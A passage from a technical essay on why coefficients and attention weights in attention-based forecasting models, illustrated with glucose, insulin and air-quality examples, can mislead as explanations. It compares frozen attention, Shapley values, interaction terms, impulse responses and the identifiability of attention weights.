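In this example, an extra unit of insulin lowers the forecast after the small meal and raises it after the large one, but the insulin display would not warn the user of this before the dose changes. Carbohydrate does not affect the scores, so the attention weights are the same for both meals. Insulin has a channel coefficient of −20, an effective coefficient of −11.5 and a contribution of −23 in both cases. The neural network that Prendin and colleagues tested in a dosing tool had also learned that insulin raises glucose. A model with attention can make the same mistake even when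 its displayed insulin coefficient has the correct sign.

This reversal can occur with one attention head, whereas the sign changes in GATSM's effective coefficients come from combining several heads. The reversal also depends on all the channels, because v_s and v̄ include all of them, so a rule about insulin alone cannot determine when it happens.

### Two channels and two time steps

A smaller example has two channels, A and B, with coefficients of 0.5 and 1. Only A affects the attention scores, with a scoring coefficient of 1, and the constant is zero. At step 1, both readings are zero. At step 2, A is zero and B is 4. The scores are equal, so the forecast is the simple average of 0 and 4, which is 2.

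Now A at step 1 rises from 0 to 1. The table shows the forecast with frozen attention, which keeps the weights from the original run, and with recomputed attention, which the model calculates from the new input.

| Run | Value of step 1 | Value of step 2 | Attention on step 1 | Attention on step 2 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| A raised, frozen attention | 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
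| A raised, recomputed attention | 0.5 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.44 |

With frozen attention, the forecast rises by 0.25, as the positive coefficient suggests. In the real model, it falls by 0.56, because A moves attention from a step with a value of 4 to one with a value of 0.5. The derivative at the original input correctly predicts a fall. It is 0.5 × [0.5 + 1 × (0 − 2)] = −0.75 per unit of A, with the value path contributing +0.25 and the attention path −1.

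In the new forecast of 1.44, A contributes +0.37, the product of 0.73, 0.5 and 1, and B contributes the remaining 1.08. Setting A to zero restores the original input and raises the forecast by 0.56, to 2. A user who saw A's contribution would naturally expect the forecast to fall by 0.37 instead.

The direction of A's effect also depends on how large A is. As A at step 1 increases from zero, the forecast falls until A reaches about 1.67. The forecast then rises because the value of step 1 is close enough to the mean, and it returns to 2 when A is about 3.9. A's listed contribution is positive throughout this increase.

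The total effect of a change of any size can still be divided between the paths, but this requires choosing how to assign the part that depends on both. When A rises by 1, the attention weight and the value of step 1 both change, and the product of the two changes belongs to neither path alone. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits this product equally. The method was developed for language models, to measure how much each word in a prompt supports or opposes a given response. It compares a run on the original prompt with a run in which neutral tokens replace the words. It multiplies each change in a value by the average of the old and new attention weights, and each change in an attention weight by the average of the old and new values.

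For channel A, the rule assigns 0.62 × 0.5 = +0.31 to the value path and 0.23 × (0.25 − 4) = −0.87 to the attention path. The two amounts add up exactly to the observed −0.56. Treating the product differently would change the two amounts but not their sum.

### What Shapley values give instead

The listed contributions are one way to divide the forecast of 1.44 between A and B. The best-known alternative is Shapley values, which come from the theory of sharing costs among a group. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) analyses a version that gives absent inputs their values from a baseline, a second set of input values chosen for comparison. The method starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one by one, and runs the model after each switch. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the forecast when that input is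 switched, taken over all possible orders.

With a baseline of zero and two channels, there are only two orders:

- If A comes first, the forecast goes from 0 to 0.37 and then, with B, to 1.44. A adds 0.37 and B adds 1.08.
- If B comes first, the forecast goes from 0 to 2 and then, with A, down to 1.44. B adds 2 and A adds −0.56.

The averages are about −0.10 for A and 1.54 for B. They add up to the same forecast as the listed contributions, but A's average has the opposite sign from its listed contribution.

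Adding A first reproduces the listed contributions exactly. When B is added, A has already moved the attention away from step 2, so B's reading of 4 adds only 1.08 instead of 2. Both channels cause the missing 0.92, because A moves the attention and B is high at the step that loses it. The listed contributions subtract the whole amount from B, while Shapley values subtract half from each channel, leaving A with 0.37 − 0.46 and B with 2 − 0.46. In this example, Liang and colleagues' rule gives the same result as Shapley values if the reference run sets both channels to zero.

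Equal division is reasonable, but it is a convention. Sundararajan and Najmi compare Shapley values with Integrated Gradients, which raises all the inputs together from the baseline and adds up the derivatives along the way. Each is the only method that satisfies a particular list of desirable properties, and the lists differ. Integrated Gradients would attribute −0.08 to A and 1.52 to B.

The choice of baseline matters more. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a baseline of zeros can produce counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Zero insulin means no dose, but no living patient has a glucose reading of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that the baseline can also be chosen to suit the decision. For a loan applicant, for example, it can match the actual input on everything the applicant cannot change. If B is outside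 the user's control, the baseline should keep B at 4. A's Shapley value is then −0.56, the total effect of A.

| Quantity | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed contribution | 0.37 | 1.08 | 1.44 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | −0.10 | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| Forecast minus the forecast with this channel set to zero | −0.56 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| Total derivative times input | −0.32 | 1.08 | 0.75 |

Three of the four numbers for B agree because B does not affect the scores, so it has no attention path. For such a channel, the listed contribution equals the amount the forecast would fall if the channel were removed.

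Shapley values account for the attention path, but they do not reliably answer what-if questions. If A at step 1 is 2 instead of 1, its Shapley value is +0.12, even though removing A would raise the forecast by 0.64. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers any method whose attributions add up to the output's difference from a baseline and, in a model without interactions, depend only on each input's own part of the model. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

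For flexible models such as neural networks, the attribution then does not guarantee a better than random guess about whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. The proof constructs models that have the same attributions but behave differently near the input in question. The glucose example shows the same problem within a single model. Insulin's contribution is −23 for both meals, but the forecast responds to a change in insulin in opposite directions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead.

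### Raising a channel at every step

The fixed coefficient is exactly right when the scores are again u · x_t and channel A rises by the same amount δ at every step of the window. Every score then rises by u_A δ. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) also proves for Transformers, so the attention weights stay the same. Every value rises by w_A δ, so their weighted average, and therefore the forecast, rises by exactly w_A δ, whatever the attention weights are and however large δ is.

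The derivative formula gives the same answer. Adding up the total effects of channel A over all steps produces

Σ_s a_s [w_A + u_A (v_s − v̄)] = w_A + u_A (v̄ − v̄) = w_A

The input at each step still affects the forecast through attention, but these effects cancel over the window. In the two-channel example, raising A by 1 at both steps of the original input gives values of 0.5 and 4.5 with equal weights, so the forecast rises by 0.5 to 2.5. Doing the same to the window in which A at step 1 was already 1 also raises the forecast by 0.5, from 1.44 to 1.94.

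A coefficient of 0.5 in this model therefore means that the forecast changes by 0.5 per unit when every reading in the channel shifts by the same amount. This is useful when a glucose sensor always reads 10 mg/dL too high, because with a glucose coefficient of 1, the forecast would also be 10 mg/dL too high. The insulin coefficient is correct but has little practical use, because people take insulin in separate doses and wouldn't add one unit every five minutes. The channels where users most want to know the effect of a decision tend to be those in which single readings change.

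The proof requires all scores to rise equally, a condition the straight-line version of GATSM nearly meets. Kim and colleagues compute each score from a weighted sum of the representations of the current step and a past step, so shifting one channel equally at every time step raises all these sums equally. If softmax were applied directly to the sums, each attention head would keep its weights, and the forecast would move by the sum of the channel's coefficients over the heads, which is also the sum in their plots of time-independent contributions. But before softmax, the model passes each weighted sum through a nonlinear function, which can make the increases unequal.

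Query-key scores, the standard choice in Transformers, break the condition in a different way. The score e_t = q · k_t multiplies a query from the current step by a key from step t. If a channel shifts at every step, the query and all the keys change:

(q + Δq) · (k_t + Δk) = q · k_t + q · Δk + Δq · k_t + Δq · Δk

The terms q · Δk and Δq · Δk are the same for every step, so softmax removes them. The term Δq · k_t differs between steps because the keys differ, so it generally changes the attention weights. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about constants learned in training, which have no effect when added to all the keys but do have one when added to the query. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) confirms the result for the keys.

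*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives the full derivative of this kind of attention, with separate terms for the values, keys and queries. If every step shifts equally, the value term gives the coefficient and the key term adds up to zero. The query term remains and is again a covariance, this time between the values and the score changes caused by the new query.

The remaining term can be large. Suppose the query in the two-channel example is the latest reading of A, and the keys are the readings of B. In the original input A is zero, so both scores are zero and the forecast is still 2. After A rises by 1 at both steps, the scores are 0 and 4, and step 2 gets 98% of the attention. The forecast rises by 2.43 instead of 0.5, to 4.43. If the keys were the readings of B multiplied by −1, step 2 would get only 2% of the attention, and the forecast would fall to 0.57. With query-key scores,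 even a shift of the whole channel can move the forecast in the opposite direction to the one its coefficient implies.

### In defence of frozen attention

The contributions listed in these examples are still correct. Suppose a shop takes 20% off any bill of at least 50 euros, and a customer buys two items priced at 45 and 10 euros. The customer pays 44 euros, and the receipt lists the items at 36 and 8. This is an accurate breakdown of the bill, but removing the item listed at 8 euros would raise the bill to 45 euros, because the discount would no longer apply.

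A contribution of +0.37 from channel A accurately describes the model's calculation. The model multiplied A's reading by 0.5 and by an attention weight of 0.73, then added the product to the forecast, with no approximation. Readers will misunderstand this number only if they take it for the effect of changing the input.

A drawback of including the attention path is that the attributions may not add up to the forecast. The last row of the table shows each input multiplied by its total derivative, a common way to turn gradients into attributions. These products add up to 0.75, but the forecast is 1.44. Ali and colleagues show that this gap comes from the covariance between the scores and the values. They recommend treating the attention weights as constants when calculating an explanation, which restores the correct sum. They also hold a scaling factor in the model's normalisation layers constant.

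Their tests covered text, molecules and images of digits. They added or removed parts of the input in order of relevance and recorded how the model's output changed. Explanations with frozen attention outperformed the alternatives in most of the tasks. This is good evidence that such explanations can rank inputs usefully, even when the model recomputes its attention during the test. It does not show that the size or sign of an input's contribution predicts how the output will respond when that input changes.

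Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, also found that a ranking can work without the attention path. They approximate a language model by giving each word a value and an importance score, then combining these as the basic attention forecaster does. They calculate the response of the output F to a small increase in the presence of word i as a_i (v_i − F), which is the same expression as the attention path for a score that rises at a rate of one.

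To rank words, they then drop F because it is the same for every word, and use a_i v_i. This is not valid in general, because the formula multiplies F by a different weight for each word. For step 1 of the two-channel example, a_i v_i is +0.37, but a_i (v_i − F) is −0.69. Even so, the simplified ranking tied with a Shapley-value method for the best average result in tests that deleted words from film reviews.

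The listed contributions show how the forecast adds up, which answers the why question in only one sense and leaves the user's other two questions unanswered. Many people who ask why also have a comparison in mind. A patient who asks whether the forecast is high because of a meal probably wants to know what it would have been without the meal, which is a what-if question.

With linear scores, describing how the model works overall takes two numbers for each channel, w_c and u_c. Leemann and colleagues tested whether a second number helps describe language models by removing up to ten random words from a text and predicting the new output. Their description, which gives each word a value and an importance score, had up to 70% less error than the closest competing method.

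## When the effective coefficient changes between forecasts

A glucose forecaster makes a new forecast every five minutes, each with its own attention weights. When a user compares this morning's explanation with this evening's, both forecasts already exist and their attention weights are fixed. The user isn't changing an input and rerunning the model, so only the value path matters, and the effective coefficient is the correct multiplier in each forecast. But that coefficient can differ a great deal between the two.

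### One attention head

In the basic model, the effective coefficient can be anywhere between zero and w_c, so it always has the same sign as w_c. The table shows the effective coefficient for insulin, whose fixed coefficient is −20, in variations of the three-step glucose window. Each unit of insulin adds 0.5 to the score of its time step.

| Insulin in the window | Attention on the dose's step | Effective coefficient | Contribution of the dose |
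|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.45 | −9.0 | −9 |
| Two units (the original example) | 0.58 | −11.5 | −23 |
| Four units | 0.79 | −15.7 | −63 |
| Two units, and two more at the next step | 0.42 | −8.4 | −17 for each dose |
| Two units, in a window of 36 steps | 0.07 | −1.4 | −3 |

Doubling the dose from two units to four almost triples its contribution, because the larger dose also has a larger multiplier. A second dose in the window reduces the first dose's attention weight and so shrinks its contribution. In a window of 36 steps (three hours of sensor readings), the multiplier is less than a tenth of the displayed −20.

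*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that a single fitted attention model can weight past time steps differently in periods of high inflation than in calm periods.

The fixed coefficient still limits a channel's total contribution. Because the attention weights sum to one, the total is w_c times a weighted average of the channel's readings, so it lies between w_c times the lowest reading and w_c times the highest. If glucose readings range from 140 to 160 and the coefficient is 1, the contribution is between 140 and 160 whatever the attention weights are. If the insulin channel records two units at one step and none elsewhere, and its coefficient is −20, the contribution can be anything from 0 to −40. The limits are therefore tight for channels that change slowly and loose for occasional events such as doses and meals.

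A channel's contribution can change sign even when its coefficient keeps the same sign. Many developers rescale each channel to have a mean of zero, as Kim and colleagues did for GATSM. A reading below the average is then negative, so its contribution has the opposite sign to the coefficient.

Some newer forecasters also allow negative attention weights, so the coefficient's sign is no longer guaranteed. One reason for allowing them is that readings close together in time can move in opposite directions. *Signed Dual Attention* (2026) proposes an attention layer that uses strong negative relationships between time steps as well as strong positive ones. In *XCTFormer* (2026), a model whose attention covers both channels and time steps, about half of the attention weights are negative at the start of training, and many are still negative at the end. The model performed only about 1.3% better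 than a version that set the negative weights to zero, so a developer could have kept all its weights non-negative with little loss in performance.

### Several attention heads

With several heads, as in GATSM, the effective coefficient is Σ_k a_(k,t) w_(k,c), which can change sign even if all attention weights are positive. Suppose a channel has coefficients of +3 in one head and −2 in the other. These sum to +1, but the effective coefficient is negative whenever the second head's attention weight is more than 1.5 times the first's.

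| Attention in head 1 | Attention in head 2 | Effective coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 − 0.2 = +1.6 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.05 − 0.7 = +0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9 |

The average attention of the two heads is 0.35 in every row, so a user who saw only that average could not distinguish the three cases. To see where the difference comes from, let ā_t be the average attention of the heads at step t and split the sum into two parts:

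Σ_k a_(k,t) w_(k,c) = ā_t Σ_k w_(k,c) + Σ_k (a_(k,t) − ā_t) w_(k,c)

The first part is the summed coefficient scaled by the average attention, and it is +0.35 in all three rows. The second part depends on how the heads differ, and it is +1.25, 0 and −1.25. The sum of the coefficients gives the right sign whenever the heads attend equally to a time step, but it can give the wrong sign when they don't. If all the coefficients of a channel have the same sign, the effective coefficient also has that sign for any positive attention weights.

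GATSM's time-independent plot uses the sum of the heads' coefficients, so it would show a multiplier of +1 for this channel in every window. A channel with coefficients of +3 and −3 would have a flat curve, and a reader would probably conclude that the model ignores it. But with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.1, its effective coefficient would be +1.5. The curves don't show whether the heads' coefficients differ, and they could differ in every GATSM that Kim and colleagues tuned, because each had between two and eight heads.

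Their plots for single windows give a little evidence of how often this matters. As in the air-quality example, the time-dependent and time-independent plots for rainfall had similar patterns, apart from delays in the average and minimum temperature. These windows therefore showed no obvious large reversals, but one window from each dataset is too few to estimate how common they are.

The time-independent plot is exactly right for a channel that has the same reading at every step, as rainfall did in the air-quality window. Each head's attention weights sum to one over the window, so the channel's total contribution is the plotted coefficient times that reading, whatever each head attends to. In the two-head example, at the step where the effective coefficient is −0.9, the heads have 0.9 and 0.4 of their attention left for the other steps. The effective coefficients at those steps sum to 2.7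 − 0.8 = +1.9, which brings the total to +1, as plotted.

Developers can also avoid the problem by giving all heads the same coefficient, much as Lim and colleagues made the heads of the Temporal Fusion Transformer share their values. The effective coefficient is then the shared coefficient times the summed attention, so its sign cannot change.

When a model forecasts several future time steps, a channel's effective coefficient can also change sign between them within a single window. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* describes a general attention model that combines the heads differently for each forecast horizon. Suppose the attention weights in two heads are 0.1 and 0.6. If a channel's coefficients in those heads are +3 and −2 for the 30-minute forecast and +3 and +1 for the 60-minute forecast, its effective coefficients are −0.9 and +0.9, respectively.

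In RETAIN, the model for medical records, each entry of a code's fixed vector plays a role similar to a head. But the gates β_t that multiply these entries can be negative, so a code's contribution can change sign even if all its entries have the same sign after the output weights are applied. If a code had only two entries, worth +3 and +2 after the output weights, gates of 0.5 and 0.5 would give +2.5, and gates of −0.5 and 0.1 would give −1.3. When Choi and colleagues reordered one patient's visits, the contributions of the heart-related codes did not change sign.

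### Averages over many forecasts

Since the effective coefficient varies, developers often average over a whole test set. One common shortcut is to average the attention weights into a static profile and multiply it by the fixed coefficients. This generally gives the wrong average contribution, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Writing E for an average over forecasts,

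E[a_t w_c x_(t,c)] = w_c (E[a_t] E[x_(t,c)] + Cov(a_t, x_(t,c)))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attention tends to be high when the reading is high and negative if attention tends to be low when the reading is high.

Suppose a channel's reading at some time step is +1 in half of the forecasts, where the step gets an attention weight of 0.8, and −1 in the other half, where it gets 0.2. The average reading is zero, so a static profile gives an average contribution of zero. The actual average is half of 0.8 w_c minus half of 0.2 w_c, or 0.3 w_c, all of which comes from the covariance between the attention weight and the reading. If the attention weights were swapped, the average would be −0.3 w_c. With a positive w_c, the average contribution would then be negative even though the effective coefficient is positive in every forecast.

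In the glucose model, a step gets more attention when it contains insulin, so attention and dose have a positive covariance. Suppose half of the windows have two units of insulin at the middle step and half have none. The middle step gets 0.58 of the attention with the dose and 0.33 without it, an average of 0.45. The static profile multiplies that average by the average dose of one unit and by −20, which gives −9.1. Insulin's actual average contribution is −11.5, so the static profile misses about a fifth of it. For an individual window with a dose, the static profile gives −18 instead of −23.

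For the same reason, a reader needs to know the covariance to calculate average contributions from GATSM's plot of average attention and its channel curves. Kim and colleagues did not plot average attention for one dataset, on deaths in intensive care, because the records vary in length and the importance of each time step differed considerably between patients.

Averaging the contributions themselves avoids this error. The result still depends on the mix of forecasts in the test set, which is an old problem in regression.

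### Interaction terms in regression

Statisticians have long fitted models in which the effect of one variable depends on another. The usual form is

Y = β_0 + β_1 X + β_2 Z + β_3 XZ

The product XZ is called an interaction term, and Z, the variable that changes the effect of X, is called the moderator. Raising X by one unit changes Y by β_1 + β_3 Z. *Understanding Interaction Models* (Brambor, Clark and Golder, 2006) emphasises that β_1 alone is the effect of X only when Z is zero. It is not a general or average effect.

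In their example, β_1 is −0.5 and β_3 is 1, so X lowers Y by 0.5 when a condition is absent (Z = 0) and raises it by 0.5 when the condition is present (Z = 1). If the condition is present half the time, the average effect is zero. If it is absent twice as often as it is present, the average is about −0.17. The relationship between the variables is the same in both cases, and only the composition of the sample has changed.

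An attention forecaster fits this form if the attention weight is the moderator. The term a_t w_c x_(t,c) is an interaction between attention and the reading, so w_c corresponds to β_3, and β_1 is zero. The channel coefficient is therefore the effect of the reading at a time step that gets all of the attention, which softmax can approach but never reach. With two or more heads, each head's attention weight is a moderator, and the combined effect can have either sign.

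Brambor and colleagues show how a coefficient can mislead when it gives the effect at an impossible value of the moderator. They use Golder's data on 522 legislative elections to estimate how the number of parties depends on whether a presidential election takes place at about the same time. The moderator is the number of presidential candidates. The coefficient for a nearby presidential election is −3.44, but this is the effect of a presidential election with no candidates, which cannot happen. The interaction term adds 0.82 for each candidate, so the estimated effect is −1.8 with two candidates and becomes positive above about four. Brambor and colleagues recommend plotting the effect and its uncertainty over the relevant range of the moderator instead of relying on the coefficient.

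Experts often make mistakes with interaction terms. Brambor and colleagues surveyed 156 articles that used them, published in three leading political science journals between 1998 and 2002. Only 16 included all the necessary terms, interpreted the coefficients correctly and calculated meaningful effects. This count combines three kinds of error, so it does not measure how many researchers misread a coefficient. But these researchers had chosen the interaction terms themselves, whereas a patient who sees "insulin: −20" may not know that insulin's effect depends on another variable.

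The analogy is limited because the number of candidates is measured separately from the date of an election, so an analyst can sensibly hold it constant while changing the date. The model calculates an attention weight from the readings, including the one whose effect the user wants to know. The interaction formula therefore describes the value path but leaves out the attention path.

### Responses that depend on history

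Economists use impulse responses, which include both paths, to describe how a forecast changes after a shock, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates. Potter (1998), in *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions*, shows that in a linear model the response does not depend on what happened before the shock, and that doubling the shock doubles the effect. If each value is φ times the previous one plus a shock, the response after n steps is φⁿ times the shock, so one coefficient is enough to describe it.

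For nonlinear models, Potter defines a generalised impulse response, which he, Koop and Pesaran had extended to several series in a 1996 paper:

response after n steps = E[Y_(t+n) | history and shock] − E[Y_(t+n) | history]

Each term is the expected future value given the information after the vertical bar. To calculate the response, the researcher first picks a history. In *More Potent Monetary Policy?* (2007), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper that follows the 1996 method, a history is the set of actual past values at a particular date. The researcher then averages over many random sequences of later shocks, because these can also affect the response. The *GIRF* help page for tsDyn, a package in the statistical language R, explains that averaging is necessary because the response in a nonlinear model can vary with the time, size and sign of the shock.

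*Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2024) gives an example of a model that works much like attention. Each value is a multiple of the previous value plus a shock, but the sign of the shock helps determine the next multiplier. The shock acts directly, by changing the current value, and indirectly, by changing the multiplier. Suppose the multiplier is 0.8 after a positive shock and 0.2 otherwise, and there is no other randomness. If the current value would have been 10 without a shock, a shock of +1 raises the next value by 6.8, from 0.2 × 10 = 2 to 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. With a different history, in which the current value would have been −10, the same shock lowers the next value by 5.2, from 0.2 × (−10) = −2 to 0.8 × (−9) = −7.2.

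An attention forecaster's history is its input window. In the glucose model, a third unit of insulin lowered the forecast by 9 after a small meal and raised it by 5 after a large one, so the response to insulin depends on history.

Some regressions account for history by estimating a separate coefficient for each state, such as recession or boom, and applying the one that fits the current state. *Semiparametric Local Projections* (2026) reports that a common method of this kind fails to recover the true responses when the state itself depends on the economy and the shock is large. Attention weights also act as a state that depends on the input, so effective coefficients have a similar weakness when a user asks about a large change.

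Researchers have begun to apply generalised impulse responses to machine-learning forecasts. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses them for models whose nonlinear form is unknown in advance. A drawback is that each combination of history and shock has its own response, so Potter treats the response as a random quantity and studies its whole distribution. He also points out that several definitions of an impulse response, including the effect of a fixed change and the slope for a tiny change, contain the same information in a linear model but not in a nonlinear one.

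### What one number can still summarise

In the basic model with one head, the fixed coefficients give exact ratios between channels. At any time step, the effective coefficients of insulin and carbohydrate are a_t × (−20) and a_t × 2, so their ratio is −10 in every forecast. With attention held fixed, one unit of insulin always offsets 10 g of carbohydrate at the same step, even though the size of each effect varies between forecasts. The ratio does not hold between different time steps, or in a model whose heads have different ratios.

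A single number can also be a useful average of varying effects. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller study what economists obtain when they fit a straight line to data from a nonlinear world. If the shock is observed and independent of everything else that affects the outcome, the line's slope is

θ = ∫ ω(x) Ψ′(x) dx

Here Ψ(x) is the average outcome when the shock equals x, and Ψ′(x) is the effect of a slightly larger shock. The weights ω(x) are never negative and add up to one, so the slope θ is a weighted average of these effects. If all the effects are positive, θ is positive too, however nonlinear the relationship is. But if a researcher adds squared or higher-order terms and the functional form is still wrong, some weights can become negative, and the estimate may have the wrong sign.

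The model learns the channel coefficient w_c together with the attention weights that multiply it, so w_c does not come from such a regression. To get a slope with this guarantee, a user could vary one reading at random, run the whole model each time and fit a line to the forecasts. The slope would then include the reading's effect on the forecast through the attention weights.

Kim and colleagues tested GATSM on a simulation in which chemotherapy and radiotherapy both shrink a tumour. They set the chemotherapy coefficient to ten times the radiotherapy coefficient, and the model's curves had the right direction for both treatments and a larger effect for chemotherapy. This is encouraging, but when the directions are this simple, even a rough average should have the right sign.

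Insulin in the glucose example is harder, because its effects differ in sign. If small and large meals are equally common, the average effect of the third unit is about −2 mg/dL. If large meals are three times as common as small ones, it is about +1 mg/dL. Both averages are correct for the same model, but neither is close to the effect after a small meal or after a large one.

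## Whether the data determine the coefficients and attention weights

Training adjusts the coefficients and attention weights to make the forecasts accurate, but a different set might have given the same forecasts with a different explanation. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits the data. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes structural identifiability, which depends on the form of the model, from practical identifiability, which depends on whether the data are informative enough.

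### Weights that can change without changing any forecast

RETAIN, the model for medical records, computes the gates β_t with the function tanh. Flipping the sign of tanh's input flips the sign of its output, so a developer can flip one gate's sign for every patient by flipping the signs of the weights that feed it. If the developer also flips the sign of the matching output weight in u, the two changes cancel and every prediction stays the same. The model has 128 gates and each can be flipped separately, so 2^128 sets of weights give identical predictions.

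In the earlier example, a code had entries worth +3 and +2 and two gates of 0.5, for a total of 2.5. If the first gate flips to −0.5 and +3 becomes −3, the total is still 2.5. But a display of the fixed part alone would show 5 before the flip and −1 after. Choi and colleagues display the whole product, so the flip does not affect their explanation.

GATSM has a similar freedom. Each channel's curve f_c feeds both the attention scores and the forecast. A developer can multiply the curve by any nonzero number s without changing any attention weight or forecast, as long as the channel's coefficients w_(k,c) and the weights that carry the curve into the scores are both divided by s. With s = −1, a rising curve with a coefficient of 2 becomes a falling curve with a coefficient of −2. The plots by Kim and colleagues show the curve multiplied by the coefficients, so this rescaling doesn't affect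 them, but the coefficients printed alone would have an arbitrary size and sign.

The basic model has no curve or gate to absorb such a change. Its coefficients can be recovered from windows in which every channel has the same reading at every time step. Attention then makes no difference, and the forecast is b + Σ_c w_c x_c. Comparing such windows gives each w_c exactly, whatever the scoring rule. The coefficients are therefore structurally identifiable, although real data may contain few such windows. With several heads, the comparison gives only the sum of each channel's coefficients across heads.

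### Many attention patterns for one window

Attention weights are much harder to pin down. In a single head, the forecast depends on the window only through the pooled input, which is the attention-weighted average of each channel. With T time steps and C channels, there are T attention weights but only C pooled numbers. A change of d_t in each attention weight leaves the pooled input the same if

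Σ_t d_t = 0 and Σ_t d_t x_(t,c) = 0 for every channel c

These are C + 1 equations in T unknowns, so at least T − C − 1 independent directions of change solve them. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives this count and also shows that some of these changes produce valid attention weights. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive.

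For GATSM's air-quality data, with 24 time steps and nine channels, there are at least 14 such directions for each head. Here the equations use the transformed readings. If a channel stays constant, as rainfall did in the window Kim and colleagues plotted, it adds no separate condition, so the minimum rises to 15.

If a single glucose channel has readings of 140, 150 and 160, attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give a weighted average of 150, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. A user would conclude from the first set of weights that the middle reading matters most and from the second that it hardly matters.

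Both patterns give glucose the same total contribution. A channel's total contribution is w_c times its pooled value, so any change in the attention weights that preserves the pooled input only changes how that total is divided between time steps. If only the forecast must stay the same, the attention weights can change in at least T − 2 independent directions, or 22 for the air-quality window, and the channel totals can change too. Suppose a window has two steps, channels A and B both have coefficients of 1, A reads 4 at step 1, B reads 4 at step 2, and the other readings are zero. The forecast is 4 plus the constant with any attention weights, but A's contribution can be anything between 0 and 4.

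One response is to remove the part of the attention that has no effect on the output, leaving what Brunner and colleagues call effective attention. In the language model BERT, whose heads use value vectors of 64 numbers, effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and diverged as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, ordinary attention peaked at a marker that separates sentences, but effective attention did not, so the peak had not influenced the output.

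Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, propose a version that sums to one. They argue that it is never negative, but with values of 0, 1 and 5 and attention weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, their formula gives weights of −0.082, 0.125 and 0.957. These produce the same output as the original weights, but users can't read them as shares because one is negative.

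Bhardwaj and colleagues object to counting every alternative attention pattern, because an alternative matters only if the model's scoring rule could have produced it. They trained a classifier on film reviews and, for each review in a sample, randomly constructed 1,000 alternatives that left an attention head's output unchanged. The model could not have produced any of them, because each query and key has only 64 numbers, which limits how varied the scores can be. The model might still be able to produce alternatives that the random construction missed.

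The objection is decisive for the basic model, whose scores have the form u · x_t. The pooled input is the slope of log Σ_t exp(u · x_t) with respect to u, and this function is convex. A convex function has the same slope at two points only if it is straight between them, and this one is straight between two values of u only when both give the same attention weights. The pooled input therefore determines the attention weights, and none of the 14 directions is available. For example, with glucose readings of 140, 150 and 160, a score proportional to glucose gives an average of 150 only when the three steps have equal weights. The weights are much less restricted when a neural network computes the scores.

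### Coefficients that the data leave open

Even a structurally identifiable coefficient can be determined only from suitable data. The table compares the original glucose model, listed first, with two versions that have the same glucose coefficient and constant. The forecasts, in mg/dL, are for the three-step window with the dose at the middle step.

| Insulin coefficient | Carbohydrate coefficient | Insulin's scoring coefficient | Two units, 40 g | Two units, no food | Three units, 40 g |
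|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2 | 0.5 | 183 | 137 | 174 |
| +20 | 0 | 0.5 | 183 | 183 | 201 |
| −40 | 4 | −0.106 | 183 | 137 | 171 |

If the wearer always takes one unit of insulin per 20 g of carbohydrate, insulin coefficients of −20 and +20 can fit the data equally well. In the original model, each unit and its 20 g of carbohydrate add −20 + 2 × 20 = +20 to the value of the time step. A model with coefficients of +20 for insulin and 0 for carbohydrate adds the same amount. The two models give the same forecast for every meal, but their forecasts differ by 46 mg/dL for a two-unit dose without food.

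The version with −40 doubles the coefficients of insulin and carbohydrate but gives the dose's step half as much attention, so the effective coefficients are the same. It matches the original whenever the dose is two units and glucose changes steadily over the window, whatever the size of the meal. But after a 100 g meal, adding a third unit of insulin raises the original model's forecast by 5 and lowers the other's by 17. Data from doses of several sizes, taken with and without food, would distinguish all three models.

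### Differences between training runs

When several sets of weights fit about equally well, the one that training reaches depends partly on chance, because training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed controls both, so repeating the training with new seeds shows how much the result depends on these random choices. The data stay the same, unlike in the scikit-learn example.

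Barić and Horvatić use such repeats to decide which coefficients of DCIts to plot. They train the model several times, usually five, on the same data and keep a coefficient only if

|mean over runs| > 1.95 × standard deviation over runs

Coefficients of −18, −19, −20, −21 and −22 pass easily, with a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 1.6. Coefficients of −25, −20, −5, 10 and 15 fail because their mean is −5 and their standard deviation is 17.7. With five runs, the threshold is about 4.4 standard errors of the mean. This is strict, but Barić and Horvatić describe the threshold as a filter for plots, not a formal hypothesis test.

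The DCIts paper tests the model on artificial data in which every series depends only on past values of the first. For one series, the true coefficients at three time lags were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The estimates were 0.09, 0.07 and 0.82, with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01. All three pass the filter, though 0.07 only narrowly.

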